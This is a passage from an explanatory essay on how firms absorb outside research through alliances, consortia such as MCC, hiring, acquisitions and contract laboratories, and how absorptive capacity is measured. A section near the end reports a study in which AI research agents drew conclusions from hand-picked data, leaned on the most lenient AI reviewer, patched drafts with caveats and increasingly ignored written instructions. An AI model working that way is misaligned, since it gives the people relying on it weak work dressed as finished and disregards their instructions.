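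The study also found no sign that Japanese firms learned more than others from their American partners, a common fear in the 1980s. If anything, they learned slightly less, but the difference was too small to be sure of. Both American and foreign firms learned less from cross-border alliances.

Legal form mattered more than one would expect from Hamel, who thought that how partners run an alliance may count for more than its structure. Among the 191 alliances, citations rose most in joint ventures with shared ownership and least in one-way contracts such as licences. Sampson writes that a jointly owned company might transfer more because staff from both parents work in it and some later go back, taking what they know. But one venture that made parts for disk drives did not let its parents recall employees without its managers' consent.

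The effect of research spending on learning changes over the life of an alliance. Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012), in *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, used cross-citations to track learning in alliances and found that it sped up and then slowed down. Firms that spent heavily on research learned more slowly than others at the beginning but considerably faster later. Similar technology helped only a little at first, but a moderate degree of similarity helped a lot later.

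Mowery and colleagues grouped together all patents applied for after 1986, so an early disadvantage for firms that do a lot of research and a later advantage could have cancelled out in their figures. Schildt and colleagues suggest that firms are limited at first by how much they can absorb and later by how much they can exploit. That fits the later advantage but makes the early disadvantage harder to explain, because firms that do a lot of research should absorb more. Perhaps their researchers are busy with their own projects when the alliance starts. A company that judged its laboratory by the first year or two of an alliance could easily cut it too soon.

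### How different should partners be?

Partners with identical knowledge can understand each other well but have nothing to teach each other. Sampson tested whether alliances do best when the partners' knowledge differs moderately, using 463 research alliances that telecommunications equipment makers and their partners began between 1991 and 1993. She compared how each firm's patents were spread over technical classes and scored the difference from 0, for the same spread, to 1, for no class in common. If one firm has 1, 2 and 3 patents in three classes and its partner has 0, 1 and 4, the difference is only about 0.09. She measured success by the number of patents each firm applied for in the four years after the alliance began, giving more weight to those that later patents cited.

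She found that firms did best when the difference was 0.62. The table uses her estimates for an otherwise typical firm. She reported the figures for 0.13, 0.62 and 1, and the others were calculated from her equation.

| Difference between partners | Expected patents, weighted by citations |
|---|---|
| 0.13 (the smallest in the sample) | 27 |
| 0.40 | 229 |
| 0.62 | 398 |
| 0.80 | 282 |
| 0.94 (the sample average) | 132 |
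| 1 | 83 |

The data show most clearly that very different partners would have done better with somewhat more in common. The left side of this curve, where very similar partners do badly, is mainly an extrapolation. The average difference was 0.94, and at least half of the observations were at or very near 1, so few alliances were close to the best value and fewer still were below it.

The effect also seems too large to come from one alliance. The typical firm had obtained about five patents in the four years before the alliance. Sampson counted all of a firm's later patents, whether or not they came out of the alliance, and large patenting firms are more likely to overlap with their partners. She controlled for earlier patents, but that may not have removed the whole difference between these firms and others.

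A jointly owned company helped most when the partners were very different. Sampson argues that when partners have more in common, an ordinary contract is cheaper to set up and lets each firm make decisions quickly.

Firms choose some of their overlap with partners, as in Kamien and Zang's model, but Sampson took the firms' technologies as they were when the alliance began.

### Access without acquisition

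Many alliances may involve no attempt to learn the partner's skills. Hamel distinguished between using a partner's skills and making them one's own, and Robert Grant and Charles Baden-Fuller later built an argument on that distinction. As Al-Laham, Amburgey and Baden-Fuller (2010) explain it in *Who is My Partner and How Do We Dance?*, each partner draws on the other's knowledge and keeps its own speciality. When one firm designs a chip and another manufactures it, each needs to know only enough about the other's work to coordinate. Their knowledge may overlap less over time, because neither has to cover the whole job.

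Many pairs in Mowery and colleagues' data grew apart, which fits this account better than a race. If either partner were racing to acquire the other's technology, we would expect at least its own citations of the other to rise. In a further test on all the alliances without shared ownership, licences and other one-way contracts tended to go with falling citations, as we would expect if firms bought a technology to avoid developing it themselves.

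But citations can also fall for other reasons. An alliance may fail, or a firm may leave the business that brought the partners together. Firms also tend to ally with companies whose patents they already cite, as the same researchers found, and some will have chosen a partner when their work happened to be unusually close. Citations between them would then fall even if the alliance had no effect. The comparison group of random pairs cannot correct for this, because those firms seldom cite each other to begin with. Specialisation is the more plausible explanation for many of these alliances, but the study does not establish it.

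One difficulty for the theory of races, which Arora and colleagues take from a 2002 article by Inkpen, is explaining why a firm that expects to lose would join. The firm might misjudge its chances, or it might gain from the alliance even on bad terms, as the slow learner did when it still made 5. Either explanation allows for some races, though probably not many. Arora and colleagues cite several studies, including Mowery's, in which few firms seemed to be racing.

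Learning races may be more of a danger in some kinds of alliance than in others, because a firm has more to learn from a competitor with capabilities it lacks. Dussauge, Garrette and Mitchell's *Learning from competing partners* compared alliances between competitors in Europe, North America and Asia. It found that outcomes differed systematically between link alliances, to which the partners bring different capabilities, and scale alliances, in which they pool similar ones.

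How much a firm learns probably also depends on how closely the partners work together. Al-Laham and colleagues expected licences to increase a biotechnology firm's patenting less than joint research, because partners in a licence hardly work together and pass on little unwritten know-how. They also warned that licences and joint research are not sharply distinct, since some biotechnology licences involve a good deal of shared knowledge.

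The two accounts imply that firms need different kinds of laboratory. A firm that wants to acquire its partner's technology needs researchers in the partner's field early, because what it knew before the alliance matters so much. A firm that only wants access can concentrate on its own speciality and keep a few people who understand the partner's work. It still needs knowledge of its own to be worth allying with, and probably to know what to look for. In *Knowledge Search in International Cooperative Ventures*, Shenkar and Li asked whether firms look for more of the knowledge they already have or for knowledge that complements it. Among 90 firms in China that were seeking partners, having complementary knowledge was a precondition for seeking any knowledge.

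## What do consortium members do with their own laboratories?

James Adams asked industrial laboratories how much they spend on learning, whereas studies of alliances usually infer learning from patents or from managers' opinions of a partnership. He approached 600 American laboratories owned by 200 manufacturers of chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment and transport equipment, and got answers covering 220 of the laboratories for 1991 and 1996. He published the study as *Learning, internal research, and spillovers* (Adams 2006), but the figures here come from the working paper.

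### What laboratories spend on learning

| Share of the average laboratory's budget | 1991 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from universities, direct spending | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Learning from universities, with researchers' time | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Learning from other firms, direct spending | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Learning from other firms, with researchers' time | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Direct spending includes journals, technical reports, consultants and travel to meetings. To estimate the cost of time, Adams assumed that researchers with doctorates spend a fifth of their hours following outside work. Including that time, learning took less than 5 percent of the budget in 1996, or about $640,000 a year at 1987 prices for the average laboratory. Fifty-six percent of laboratories reported no direct spending on learning from universities, and 31 percent reported none on learning from other firms.

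Managers probably left out of these figures the learning that happens in the course of research, which Cohen and Levinthal's account treats as most of a firm's learning. The figures therefore don't mean that a firm could replace its laboratory with a small reading and travel budget. Adams also suspects that managers left this learning out, because learning seemed to matter more than its cost would suggest. Laboratories that spent a larger share of their budget on learning obtained more patents, and he attributes about 12 percent of the effect of research spending on patents to learning. He found no reliable effect of learning on cost savings or the value of new products.

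The survey also provides evidence on whether firms do more research when there is more to learn. Where federally funded university research in their fields was 10 percent larger, laboratories spent roughly 6 percent more on learning from universities, 8 percent more on learning from other firms, and 5.5 percent more on their own research. Where other firms' research was 10 percent larger, they spent about 1 percent more on learning from those firms and hardly any more on their own research.

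The 1989 model's prediction holds up better for university science than for other firms' research. If consortium members behave similarly, a programme close to basic science should lead them to do more research in-house, while one close to product development should mostly lead them to travel and read more. But the government may fund universities most heavily in promising fields, where firms would do more research anyway. Adams also measured all the outside research relevant to a laboratory, not the results of any consortium.

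### How MCC handed over its results

MCC, a consortium that ten American computer and semiconductor companies founded in 1982, is an example of how relations between a shared laboratory and its members can go wrong. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*, each member paid $500,000 to join, then subscribed to the research programmes it wanted and could use only the results of those. The National Academies put the budget at about $55 million a year, or nearly $3 million for each of about 20 members.

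Gibson and Rogers told the story of the MCC consortium in their 1994 book, *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, which Cassiman (1998) quotes at length in *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability*. The founders expected that getting technology to the members would be the hardest part. They planned for members to lend researchers to MCC for several years. Those researchers would then return to their companies and explain the work to their colleagues.

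The members would not send MCC their best people. Bobby Inman, MCC's first chief executive, turned down many of the researchers they offered and recruited elsewhere. By the mid-1980s about 65 percent of the researchers came from companies outside the consortium, 20 percent from universities and government laboratories, and only about 15 percent from the members. MCC got strong researchers this way, but most of them had no colleagues at a member company to go back to.

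MCC therefore relied on meetings and written reports, and Inman later said people weren't reading the reports. Those who did often had little influence in their companies. Gibson told Texas Monthly about an employee in Dallas who became interested in a result but couldn't get the money for a two-day trip to Austin to learn about it, even though the employee's company was paying millions for the research.

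Some results were also hard for the members to use. From 1985 to 1988, MCC wrote 70 percent of its chip-design programs in LISP, a language none of the members adopted. A member without LISP programmers would presumably have struggled to adapt the programs, although commercial design software soon made them unnecessary.

If Cohen and Levinthal are right, members with a research group on the same subject should have found MCC's results easiest to use. However, Laszlo Belady, who ran the software programme, said that the researchers whom members sent to review MCC's work saw it as a competitor for their own funding. The people best able to understand the results thus had a reason to dismiss them. NCR did better by regularly sending visiting scientists to look for technology it could use. But neither Cassiman nor Texas Monthly compares members that had a matching group with those that did not.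 Members without one plausibly struggled more, but MCC's history does not establish this.

### What MCC changed

Grant Dove, who succeeded Inman, shortened many projects. Members also moved responsibility for MCC from their top managers to their product divisions, hoping that the divisions would value research they were paying for. The divisions wanted packaged technology within one to three years. In the models' terms, they tried to make the research easier to absorb instead of building their own ability to absorb it.

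This worsened the competition for money between MCC and its members' own laboratories. It also drove researchers away. The share leaving each year rose from 3 percent under Inman to 20 percent under Dove.

MCC then began to let researchers start companies around results that no member wanted to develop. Katherine Hammer had written software at MCC that moved data between databases, but none of its sponsors would bring it to market. Her own firm sold $3.5 million worth of it in its first full year. The research was evidently usable, so its sponsors may have lacked interest more than understanding. Craig Fields, the next chief executive, promoted such companies so eagerly that members felt neglected. His successor, John McRary, closed the subsidiary set up for these companies and wanted to return to the original plan of borrowing staff from members.

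Smilor and Gibson (1991), in *Technology transfer in multi-organizational environments*, used interviews, records and a survey to study how technology moved out of MCC. They concluded that communication, distance, motivation and equivocality (how open the technology is to different interpretations) were central. Only equivocality closely resembles the difficulty of absorption in the economic models. A member could have an excellent laboratory and still get little from MCC if its staff had no reason to use MCC's work.

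### Better researchers, less suitable research

Cassiman uses MCC to illustrate a model of why firms set up a common laboratory. Good scientists like to choose their own projects, but a company that employs them will be tempted to interfere once they have joined. In a consortium, each member can rely on the others to find out which projects would be profitable, so all of them do less of this work and the researchers have more freedom. A consortium can therefore attract better scientists than a member could hire for its own laboratory.

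But the scientists may choose projects that don't suit the members. Suppose, for illustration, that scientists left to themselves pick the project their employer would have wanted one time in five. A single company works out which project is best and insists on it 70 percent of the time, while a consortium does so only 30 percent of the time. The company then gets the right project 76 percent of the time, and the consortium 44 percent. For the consortium's research to be worth as much in total, its scientists must be good enough to make each right project worth about 73 percent more than the company's.

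Cassiman cites researchers' departures from MCC as support, since division managers know better which projects they want and can interfere more easily. Those researchers had lost both funding and freedom, so the case can't show which loss mattered more.

The model leaves out the work of absorbing results, but it implies that the more freedom a consortium gives its scientists, the less closely their findings will fit any member's needs, and the more work members will have to do to adapt them. A member would also want its own laboratory for the projects it insists on choosing.

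### Devices for passing on knowledge

MCC's difficulties might be specific to MCC. Majewski's *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D* examines the contracts of 142 ventures registered under the National Cooperative Research Act and its 1993 extension, about 15 percent of all those registered. The contracts show what members agreed to do, but not how well it worked.

Members seldom exchange staff. Only 19 of the 128 ventures that Majewski sorted into types let scientists or engineers move between firms. Rivals and large consortia were less likely to allow it. Yet MCC's founders had meant to rely on staff exchanges, which McRary called the best way to transfer technology. He thought SEMATECH, an American consortium for semiconductor manufacturing, used them well.

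In 56 of the 128 ventures, the members paid an outside organisation to do most of the research. Competitors did this more often. When members' industries overlapped by one standard deviation more than average, the chance of outsourcing rose from 47 percent to nearly 72 percent. Majewski argues that rivals outsource to share costs without revealing their own know-how. A few of these ventures still let staff move between members or licensed members' earlier patents, which suggests to her that some members kept running parallel projects of their own.

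In most of the other ventures, the members did the research themselves. In 19 of the 128, each member did a separate part of the research and kept the rights to its own results. These firms could hardly close their laboratories when they joined, because the consortium's research took place there. The question of why members keep their laboratories applies mainly to consortia that, like MCC, have a central laboratory or hire an outside one.

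Advisory boards are another common device. MCC had a board of directors with one representative from each member, and a technical board of outside reviewers who advised on long-term research. A board can steer a programme towards what members need and so make the programme's results easier to use, but it meets too rarely to teach a company's engineers much. Inman also held meetings of a scientific panel but still had trouble communicating with the members.

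### Who joins

If absorptive capacity matters, consortia should appeal most to firms that already do research in the field. The evidence on this is thin, and much of it concerns industries instead of individual firms. In American manufacturing, Cassiman found that industries where a larger share of research-performing firms also did basic research had fewer registered ventures, and that those ventures had fewer members. He takes this as support for his model, in which a company whose basic research leads readily to products can let its scientists choose their projects and has less need of partners.

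His finding seems to count against the idea that basic research draws firms into consortia by helping them absorb the results. But it doesn't show which firms within an industry joined, and the few that do basic research may be the ones that join the industry's ventures.

Software was the most common subject among the registered ventures in Majewski's sample, and many dealt with pollution, including car emissions and oil refining. About a fifth of all the ventures had a university as a member, and 7 percent had a national laboratory. Some of the environmental ventures exist to meet regulations, so their members may need to absorb little beyond a working method.

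Mariko Sakakibara studied consortia in Japan, where the government created and paid for large programmes. According to Cassiman, she found in 1997 that members saw rather intangible benefits, such as training for their researchers and greater awareness of research. Managers recognised more tangible benefits in projects aimed at emerging industries. Training and awareness are both forms of absorptive capacity. If members join partly to train their staff, the consortium is building up their laboratories, and closing them would make no sense.

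These are managers' opinions, and they don't show what members later spent on their own research. Even for SEMATECH, economists disagree about whether membership led companies to cut their research budgets.

### Interviews in the car industry

Dyer and Powell's *Perspectives on the Determinants of Success in ATP-sponsored R&D Joint Ventures* draws on interviews with participants in 18 ventures working on technology for car manufacturing. The ventures had 2 to 21 members, and the US government's Advanced Technology Program paid about half their costs.

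Participants thought ventures did better when the members had worked together before, numbered no more than about eight, and were not direct competitors. They also complained about staff turnover, because people who leave take knowledge and relationships with them. But nobody raised turnover as a problem where the leading firms had large, established research groups. Turnover seemed to do more harm in small firms and young ventures.

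This fits Cohen and Levinthal's claim that a firm's absorptive capacity depends on having more than one person who can understand outside research. In a large group, several people may understand the joint work, so the firm can lose one of them and still follow it. The group may also have someone available to take over the departing person's share of the research, which would help the firm contribute to the venture whether or not it helped the firm learn. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, and Dyer and Powell describe their findings as suggestive.

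### Telling the explanations apart

A member may keep its laboratory to absorb the consortium's results, to stay ahead of the other members, or to work on topics the consortium leaves out. These reasons lead to different predictions.

| | Absorption | Rivalry | Topics left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory works on | The consortium's subject, or something close to it | Whatever gives the firm an edge over other members | Subjects the consortium does not cover |
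| If the other members were not competitors | The firm would still need it | The firm would have less reason to keep it | The firm would still need it |
| If the consortium delivered finished machines instead of reports | The firm could shrink it | Little change | Little change |

Majewski's contracts are evidence that rivalry affects how firms organise a venture, but they provide little evidence about why members keep their own laboratories. Rivalry and absorption are also hard to separate as reasons for keeping one. Rivals avoid the staff exchanges that make results easier to learn, so a firm whose partners are competitors may need more research of its own to understand the common programme.

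Companies might also keep laboratories simply because closing them is unpleasant. Gibson thought that when MCC's members were losing money on mainframe computers, it was probably easier for them to cut their payments to MCC than to lay off colleagues down the hallway. If that is why a laboratory survives, its survival doesn't show how much the member needs it.

MCC's structure would have allowed a better test, because members chose which programmes to pay for. A company might have had its own researchers in chip packaging but none in software design. If it used more of MCC's results in packaging than in software, neither its general management nor its rivalry with other members could easily explain the difference. None of these studies made this comparison, which would need a list of each member's research groups and a record of the MCC results it adopted.

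Even that test would have a weakness, since companies tend to have researchers in the subjects they care about most. The most convincing evidence would come from members that lost a research group for an unrelated reason, such as the sale of a division, but kept paying for the same programme. If firms keep laboratories to absorb outside research, those members should have used fewer of the programme's results afterwards.

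## Can a firm buy the ability to learn instead of building it?

A consortium member that lost its research group could still use the programme's results by hiring experienced people, buying a company that has them, paying a contract laboratory, or waiting until somebody sells the result as a finished product. If these options work well enough, a firm can buy the ability to learn and does not need its own laboratory.

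Cohen and Levinthal reject only part of this objection, replying that much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm. They thought hiring, consultants and acquisitions are of limited use when a firm has to combine what it buys with its other activities, because people learn a firm's unwritten routines only by working there.

### Hiring

As evidence, they cite Denis Lee and Thomas Allen's 1982 study, *Integrating New Technical Staff*. The figures here come from the working paper, *Organizational Integration of New Technical Staff* (Lee and Allen, 1981). On randomly chosen days over 15 weeks, the technical staff of one large chemical laboratory ticked the names of everyone they had discussed a technical subject with. Lee and Allen then compared 68 people who had worked there for less than two years with 175 veterans.

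The newcomers were knowledgeable. About 70 percent had worked elsewhere, and they published 0.43 papers a year on average, compared with 0.16 for veterans. They also talked to outsiders as often as veterans did. But they had 3.3 technical conversations a week with colleagues in departments such as marketing and production, compared with 5.3 for veterans.

The gap was widest in development, where engineers turn ideas into products and processes. New development engineers had less than a third as many contacts with other divisions of the laboratory as veterans, and only a sixth as many where technology or markets were changing fast. Managers' ratings of 58 projects suggest that development projects did better when their staff talked more with other divisions, marketing and production, while research projects did better when their staff had more professional contacts outside the company. New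 researchers had about as many of these outside contacts as veterans.

A consortium member could probably hire a scientist to follow the programme's basic research, since researchers use much the same terms everywhere. Newly hired engineers would have more trouble turning the results into products, because they would first have to learn the company's design standards and constraints.

The study is weaker evidence on how long this takes, because Lee and Allen did not measure the time. They took the two-year cutoff from a 1971 thesis by Peter Gerstberger, who found that new technical staff need about two years to join a laboratory's network. They also cite Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews, who found in 1966 that scientists were most creative in their first three years with an organisation but most useful only after four or five. The veterans in the chemical laboratory had chosen to stay, and those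 who never fitted in had presumably left, so the comparison may exaggerate how much newcomers settle in with time. The study also covers only one laboratory, with a fairly mature technology.

Lee and Allen regarded hiring as one of the best ways to bring in outside knowledge, but on their evidence it is slow. Whether a firm can accept the delay depends on how often it needs new expertise. Suppose a small research team costs $4 million a year. A new result is worth $30 million to a firm that can use it at once, and loses a third of its remaining value with each year of delay. A firm that starts hiring when the result appears, and needs two years to be ready, gets $13.3 million, which is $16.7 million less. If such a result has a 20 percent chance of appearing in any year, having no team costs the firm about $3.3 million a year on average, less than the team would. At 30 percent it costs $5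 million, and the firm should keep the team. This leaves out the pay of later hires and assumes that the firm would notice the result without a team.

### Buying a company

A firm can also buy a research team that already works well together. According to Arora and Gambardella (1995), in *The Division of Innovative Labor in Biotechnology*, two drug companies bought biotechnology firms in 1986 for nearly opposite reasons. Eli Lilly had entered biotechnology early and bought Hybritech for its skill with monoclonal antibodies. Bristol-Myers was strong in marketing but did less research, and it bought Genetic Systems and Oncogen to gain general expertise in biotechnology.

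Bristol-Myers was buying almost pure absorptive capacity. If late entrants can do this, lockout is less final than Cohen and Levinthal feared. But the buyer still ends up owning a laboratory, so the purchase only saves it from building one. The acquired staff are also new to the buyer, and may take as long as the engineers Lee and Allen studied to learn whom to talk to. These two cases show what the buyers wanted, but not whether they got it.

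Choosing which firm to buy also takes knowledge. Arora and Gambardella argue that experienced companies can judge more accurately what a small firm's specialised skills will add to their own. A less experienced company might start by buying a minority stake, which lets it watch the smaller firm's research from inside. American Home Products bought 13.5 percent of California Biotechnology in 1986, and the two companies made agreements on heart drugs and other products that year.

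### Contract laboratories

American manufacturers could buy contract research from the early days of industrial laboratories. In 1916 John J. Carty of the Bell telephone system expected small manufacturers to take their problems to independent laboratories. He thought the fees would let these laboratories grow until each client had the equivalent of a big company's research department. Forty years later the economist George Stigler still expected specialised laboratories to spread.

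American industrial research mostly moved inside companies rather than to independent organisations. Mowery (1995), in *The Boundaries of the U.S. Firm in R&D*, reports that independent organisations' share of the scientific professionals in this research fell from 15.2 percent in 1921 to 6.9 percent in 1946. The independent organisations were growing, but company laboratories grew much faster.

Drawing on earlier work that includes *The relationship between intrafirm and contractual forms of industrial research* (Mowery, 1983), Mowery reports that these laboratories mostly did simple jobs, such as analysing materials, and avoided open-ended research. Between 1930 and 1940, 43.6 percent of the Battelle Institute's clients had laboratories of their own, as did 51.8 percent of the Mellon Institute's and 22.8 percent of Arthur D. Little's. All three shares were well above that for manufacturers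 generally. For Arthur D. Little's few complex projects, the share was 69.6 percent.

Firms without laboratories were therefore a large part of the market, and made up more than three quarters of Arthur D. Little's clients. They could buy a test or an analysis, but the buyers of more difficult work were mainly firms with their own researchers. This fits Mowery's view that a client needs expertise to choose a contractor, set it a feasible problem, judge its work and apply the results.

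The figures fit other explanations too. Firms with laboratories may have had more difficult problems. Contracts for uncertain research are also hard to write because nobody can list every outcome in advance, and when there are few laboratories to choose from, either side can exploit the other's dependence. Contract laboratories might have avoided such work for these reasons even if their clients could easily have absorbed the results.

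In a comment printed with Mowery's chapter, the economic historian Joel Mokyr objected that nobody can measure these contracting costs accurately, so we cannot tell whether companies came to rely on their own research because buying it had become harder or because specialists had less to offer. He also doubted that knowledge flows freely inside large companies, whose managers may reject a new idea more easily when it comes from their own employees.

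### Finished technology

When a supplier builds a finding into a machine, it does most of the absorbing for its customers and spreads the cost over all of them. Patents help by letting an inventor reveal an idea to a buyer with less risk of losing it, but a licence gives the buyer the right to use the idea and not necessarily the skill to do so.

Even complete written instructions may take a good deal of work to use. Mowery repeats Arrow's example from the Second World War, when Britain gave the United States the plans for the jet engine and American engineers needed ten months to redraw them to fit American practice. He also cites a 1963 survey in which Japanese manufacturers spent, on average, a third of their research budgets on finding and adapting foreign technology.

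Ceccagnoli and Jiang (2013), in *The Cost of Integrating External Technologies*, include this work in a model of licensing. A small inventor can license its technology to an established firm or enter the market and compete with that firm. The established firm has to pay to fit a licensed technology into its products. This integration cost is lower if the firm has more absorptive capacity, and higher if research in the industry is closely tied to manufacturing and marketing. The inventor can also do part of the work if it is good at explaining its technology and passing on the know-how.

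Suppose a technology earns 100 if only the established firm sells it, and 40 for each firm if the inventor competes. To compete, the inventor would have to spend 15 on factories and salespeople, and the established firm 15 on an alternative technology. Negotiating a licence costs each side 5. Before the cost of integrating the technology into the established firm, the two firms together make 90 with a licence and 50 without one, so a licence is worthwhile if integration costs less than 40. If it costs 60, they compete. The licence becomes worthwhile again if the inventor can halve that cost by helping, though an established firm with a good laboratory might need no help.

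The inventor's skill at passing on knowledge should therefore matter most when buyers have little absorptive capacity. Ceccagnoli and Jiang tested this using the licensing deals of 519 small American companies with many patents, across 38 industries from 1996 to 2007. As they predicted, inventors that were better at transferring knowledge licensed more, and the advantage was greater in industries where buyers' absorptive capacity was weak or where research was closely tied to production. However, they could measure buyers' absorptive capacity only by industry, so the test does not compare buyers within the same industry.

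A consortium is in a similar position to the inventor. If it spends more on handing over its results, members with weak laboratories should gain the most and may need to build less research capacity of their own. In an industry such as chip making, where a new process can force changes in product design, even a very helpful consortium will probably leave much of the work to its members.

### Knowing what to buy

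All these purchases require the firm to choose what to buy, and choosing well is a different skill from using what it buys. Arora and Gambardella (1994), in *Evaluating technological information and utilizing it*, found that firms with more scientific capability, which helps them choose, enter fewer but better-selected research collaborations, while firms with more technological capability, which helps them use the results, enter more.

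Suppose ten projects are on offer at a cost of 10 each. Three will succeed and bring in 40 each, and the rest will bring in nothing. A firm that cannot tell them apart expects revenue of 12 from each, so it joins all ten and makes a profit of 20. A firm with scientists who can spot the good ones joins three and makes 90. If the first firm is also worse at using results and earns only 30 from a success, it expects revenue of 9 from each project, which is less than the cost, so it joins none.

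The number of alliances or licences a firm has is a poor guide to its absorptive capacity. A firm that cannot choose which outside knowledge to use gains little from buying help to use it, because it will pay contractors and equipment suppliers to develop the wrong things. Lee and Allen's results suggest that scientists hired by such a firm could judge the research fairly quickly. As newcomers, they would find it harder to judge whether a promising finding suits the firm's own factories and customers.

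### AI agents

AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, might supply some of this ability to any firm that rents them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do research, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the model and further credit for experiments. The human researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' write-ups.

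The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The human authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

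The way the agents handled criticism is most relevant to absorption. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But the reviews listed the fatal faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the design. When one outside review tool was much more lenient than the others, both agents relied too heavily on it.

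Absorbing a consortium's results is easier than producing original research. Much of the work is rebuilding someone else's method and checking that it works, and Kirgis and colleagues note that agents can now reproduce published research far better than they could two years earlier. Agents may therefore already reduce the engineering a member needs to do. The experiment gives less reason to trust agents to decide which outside results are worth absorbing, although it did not test this directly. The agents judged only their own drafts, and because both papers were poor, we cannot tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

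Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways in a run on one of the questions. The weakness in judgement may not last, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

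If agents make absorption cheaper, consortium members could keep smaller laboratories and still learn more, as in the earlier five-member example. But rivals can rent the same agents and would learn more from whatever a firm leaks, so the firm would have less reason to do the research.

Agents are newcomers too, without the unwritten knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm's own staff must have. In this experiment they ignored even written instructions more often as the days went on. Their supplier can also decide what they will do. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. A company that had closed its laboratory and relied on rented agents would have little protection if the supplier imposed a similar limit in the company's field.

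## What do studies measure when they measure absorptive capacity?

Whether a firm can replace its laboratory with hired staff, contractors or software depends on how well it would use outside research without one. Researchers can't observe this ability, called absorptive capacity, directly, so they use proxies such as research spending, patents or managers' answers to a questionnaire. How useful absorptive capacity appears to be depends heavily on which proxy they choose.

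### How a process became a quantity

Cohen and Levinthal described absorptive capacity as something that people in a firm do. To compare hundreds of firms, researchers needed a number, and many used research intensity, the share of sales that a firm spends on research, because it is easy to get from company accounts. Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, the working paper of their 2010 review, report that most statistical studies use indirect measures like this. They repeat a warning by Mowery and colleagues that research intensity "measures inputs to the creation of capabilities" and is almost no guide to whether the capabilities changed.

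Research spending also pays for a firm's own discoveries. In the earlier illustration with 100 units of outside knowledge, a firm that raises its research from 10 units to 20 raises its total knowledge from 60 to 86.7. Ten of the extra units are its own findings, and the other 16.7 come from better absorption. If there were nothing outside to absorb, the firm would still gain its 10 units, and a researcher who used spending to measure absorptive capacity would still conclude that it promotes innovation. To separate the two effects, a study has to compare firms that can reach a lot of outside knowledge with firms that can reach little, because only absorption becomes more valuable when there is more to absorb.

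The same problem is worse with patents. According to Volberda and colleagues, a 1993 study of the drug industry by Nicholls-Nixon measured absorptive capacity by a firm's patents, new products and reputation. A study that uses this measure to test whether absorptive capacity leads to new products is partly comparing new products with themselves.

Dividing research spending by sales can also make growing firms appear to have less absorptive capacity. Zou, Ertug and George (2018), in *The capacity to innovate*, combined the results of 241 studies and found that older firms had slightly less absorptive capacity than younger ones, although Cohen and Levinthal's theory suggests that firms accumulate it. Among publicly listed companies, larger ones also scored lower. The way research intensity is calculated may explain some of this. If a firm's sales double from $200 million to $400 million while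 its research spending grows from $10 million to $15 million, its research intensity falls from 5 to 3.75 percent, even though it spends 50 percent more on research and its researchers probably understand at least as much as before.

### The charge of reification

*The Reification of Absorptive Capacity* (Lane, Koka and Pathak, 2006) analysed 289 papers from 14 journals and argued that researchers had reified the concept, treating it as a thing that needs no further explanation. According to the summary of its results in *Absorptive Capacity: A Process Perspective* (Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues, 2008), most of the papers mentioned the 1990 article only in passing. Just 64 of the 289 (22 percent) discussed the concept fully, and four made a serious attempt to extend it.

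Passing mentions do little harm, since researchers often cite a familiar idea to explain a side result. Most of the 289 papers did not cite one another, which is more worrying because researchers who use different measures under the same name are unlikely to notice conflicting results if they don't read each other's work.

Lane and colleagues also objected that later work had followed Cohen and Levinthal's statistics on research spending and neglected their broader discussion of how organisations learn. Researchers had therefore paid little attention to management techniques, marketing knowledge and manufacturing know-how. This gap matters for consortia, which often work on production processes.

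Lane and colleagues proposed a model with separate causes, processes and outcomes instead of a single quantity. In their model, a firm explores outside knowledge, transforms it by combining it with what it already knows, and exploits the result. Easterby-Smith and colleagues agreed that the focus on research was narrow, but blamed the methods for the lack of new ideas. In their view, large statistical studies are good for testing theories but poor for developing them.

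Volberda and colleagues mapped the keywords of 1,213 publications from 1992 to 2005 that cited the 1990 article. Most of the work concerned research spending and technology, and hardly any keywords referred to individuals or managers. Keywords are better evidence of how authors present a paper than of what they measured, but the result agrees with the closer reading by Lane and colleagues.

Their more basic complaint is that nobody has shown how individual employees' learning adds up to a firm's learning. They think Cohen and Levinthal used the psychology of memory mainly as a metaphor for organisations. A single number for the whole firm hides this missing step, because it is the same whether one engineer understands everything or fifty each understand a part.

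### Understanding much and applying little

Zahra and George (2002), in *Absorptive Capacity: A Review, Reconceptualization, and Extension*, divided the process of absorbing outside knowledge into four steps. A firm acquires the knowledge, assimilates it (works out what it means), transforms it by combining it with its own knowledge, and exploits it in products or operations. They called the ability to do the first two steps potential absorptive capacity and the ability to do the last two realised absorptive capacity.

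Suppose two members of a consortium each have access to 100 research results a year.

| Results per year | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquires | 80 | 25 |
| Assimilates | 60 | 20 |
| Transforms | 10 | 18 |
| Exploits | 6 | 15 |

Firm A has a large laboratory whose scientists read nearly everything, but its product divisions rarely act on what they hear. Firm B has a few engineers who work closely with its factories. The ratio of results exploited to results assimilated is 0.10 for A and 0.75 for B. A would probably rank higher on research intensity, although B gets more than twice as much use out of the same subscription. If A hired enough scientists to understand 90 results, at the same ratio it would exploit 9, still fewer than B.

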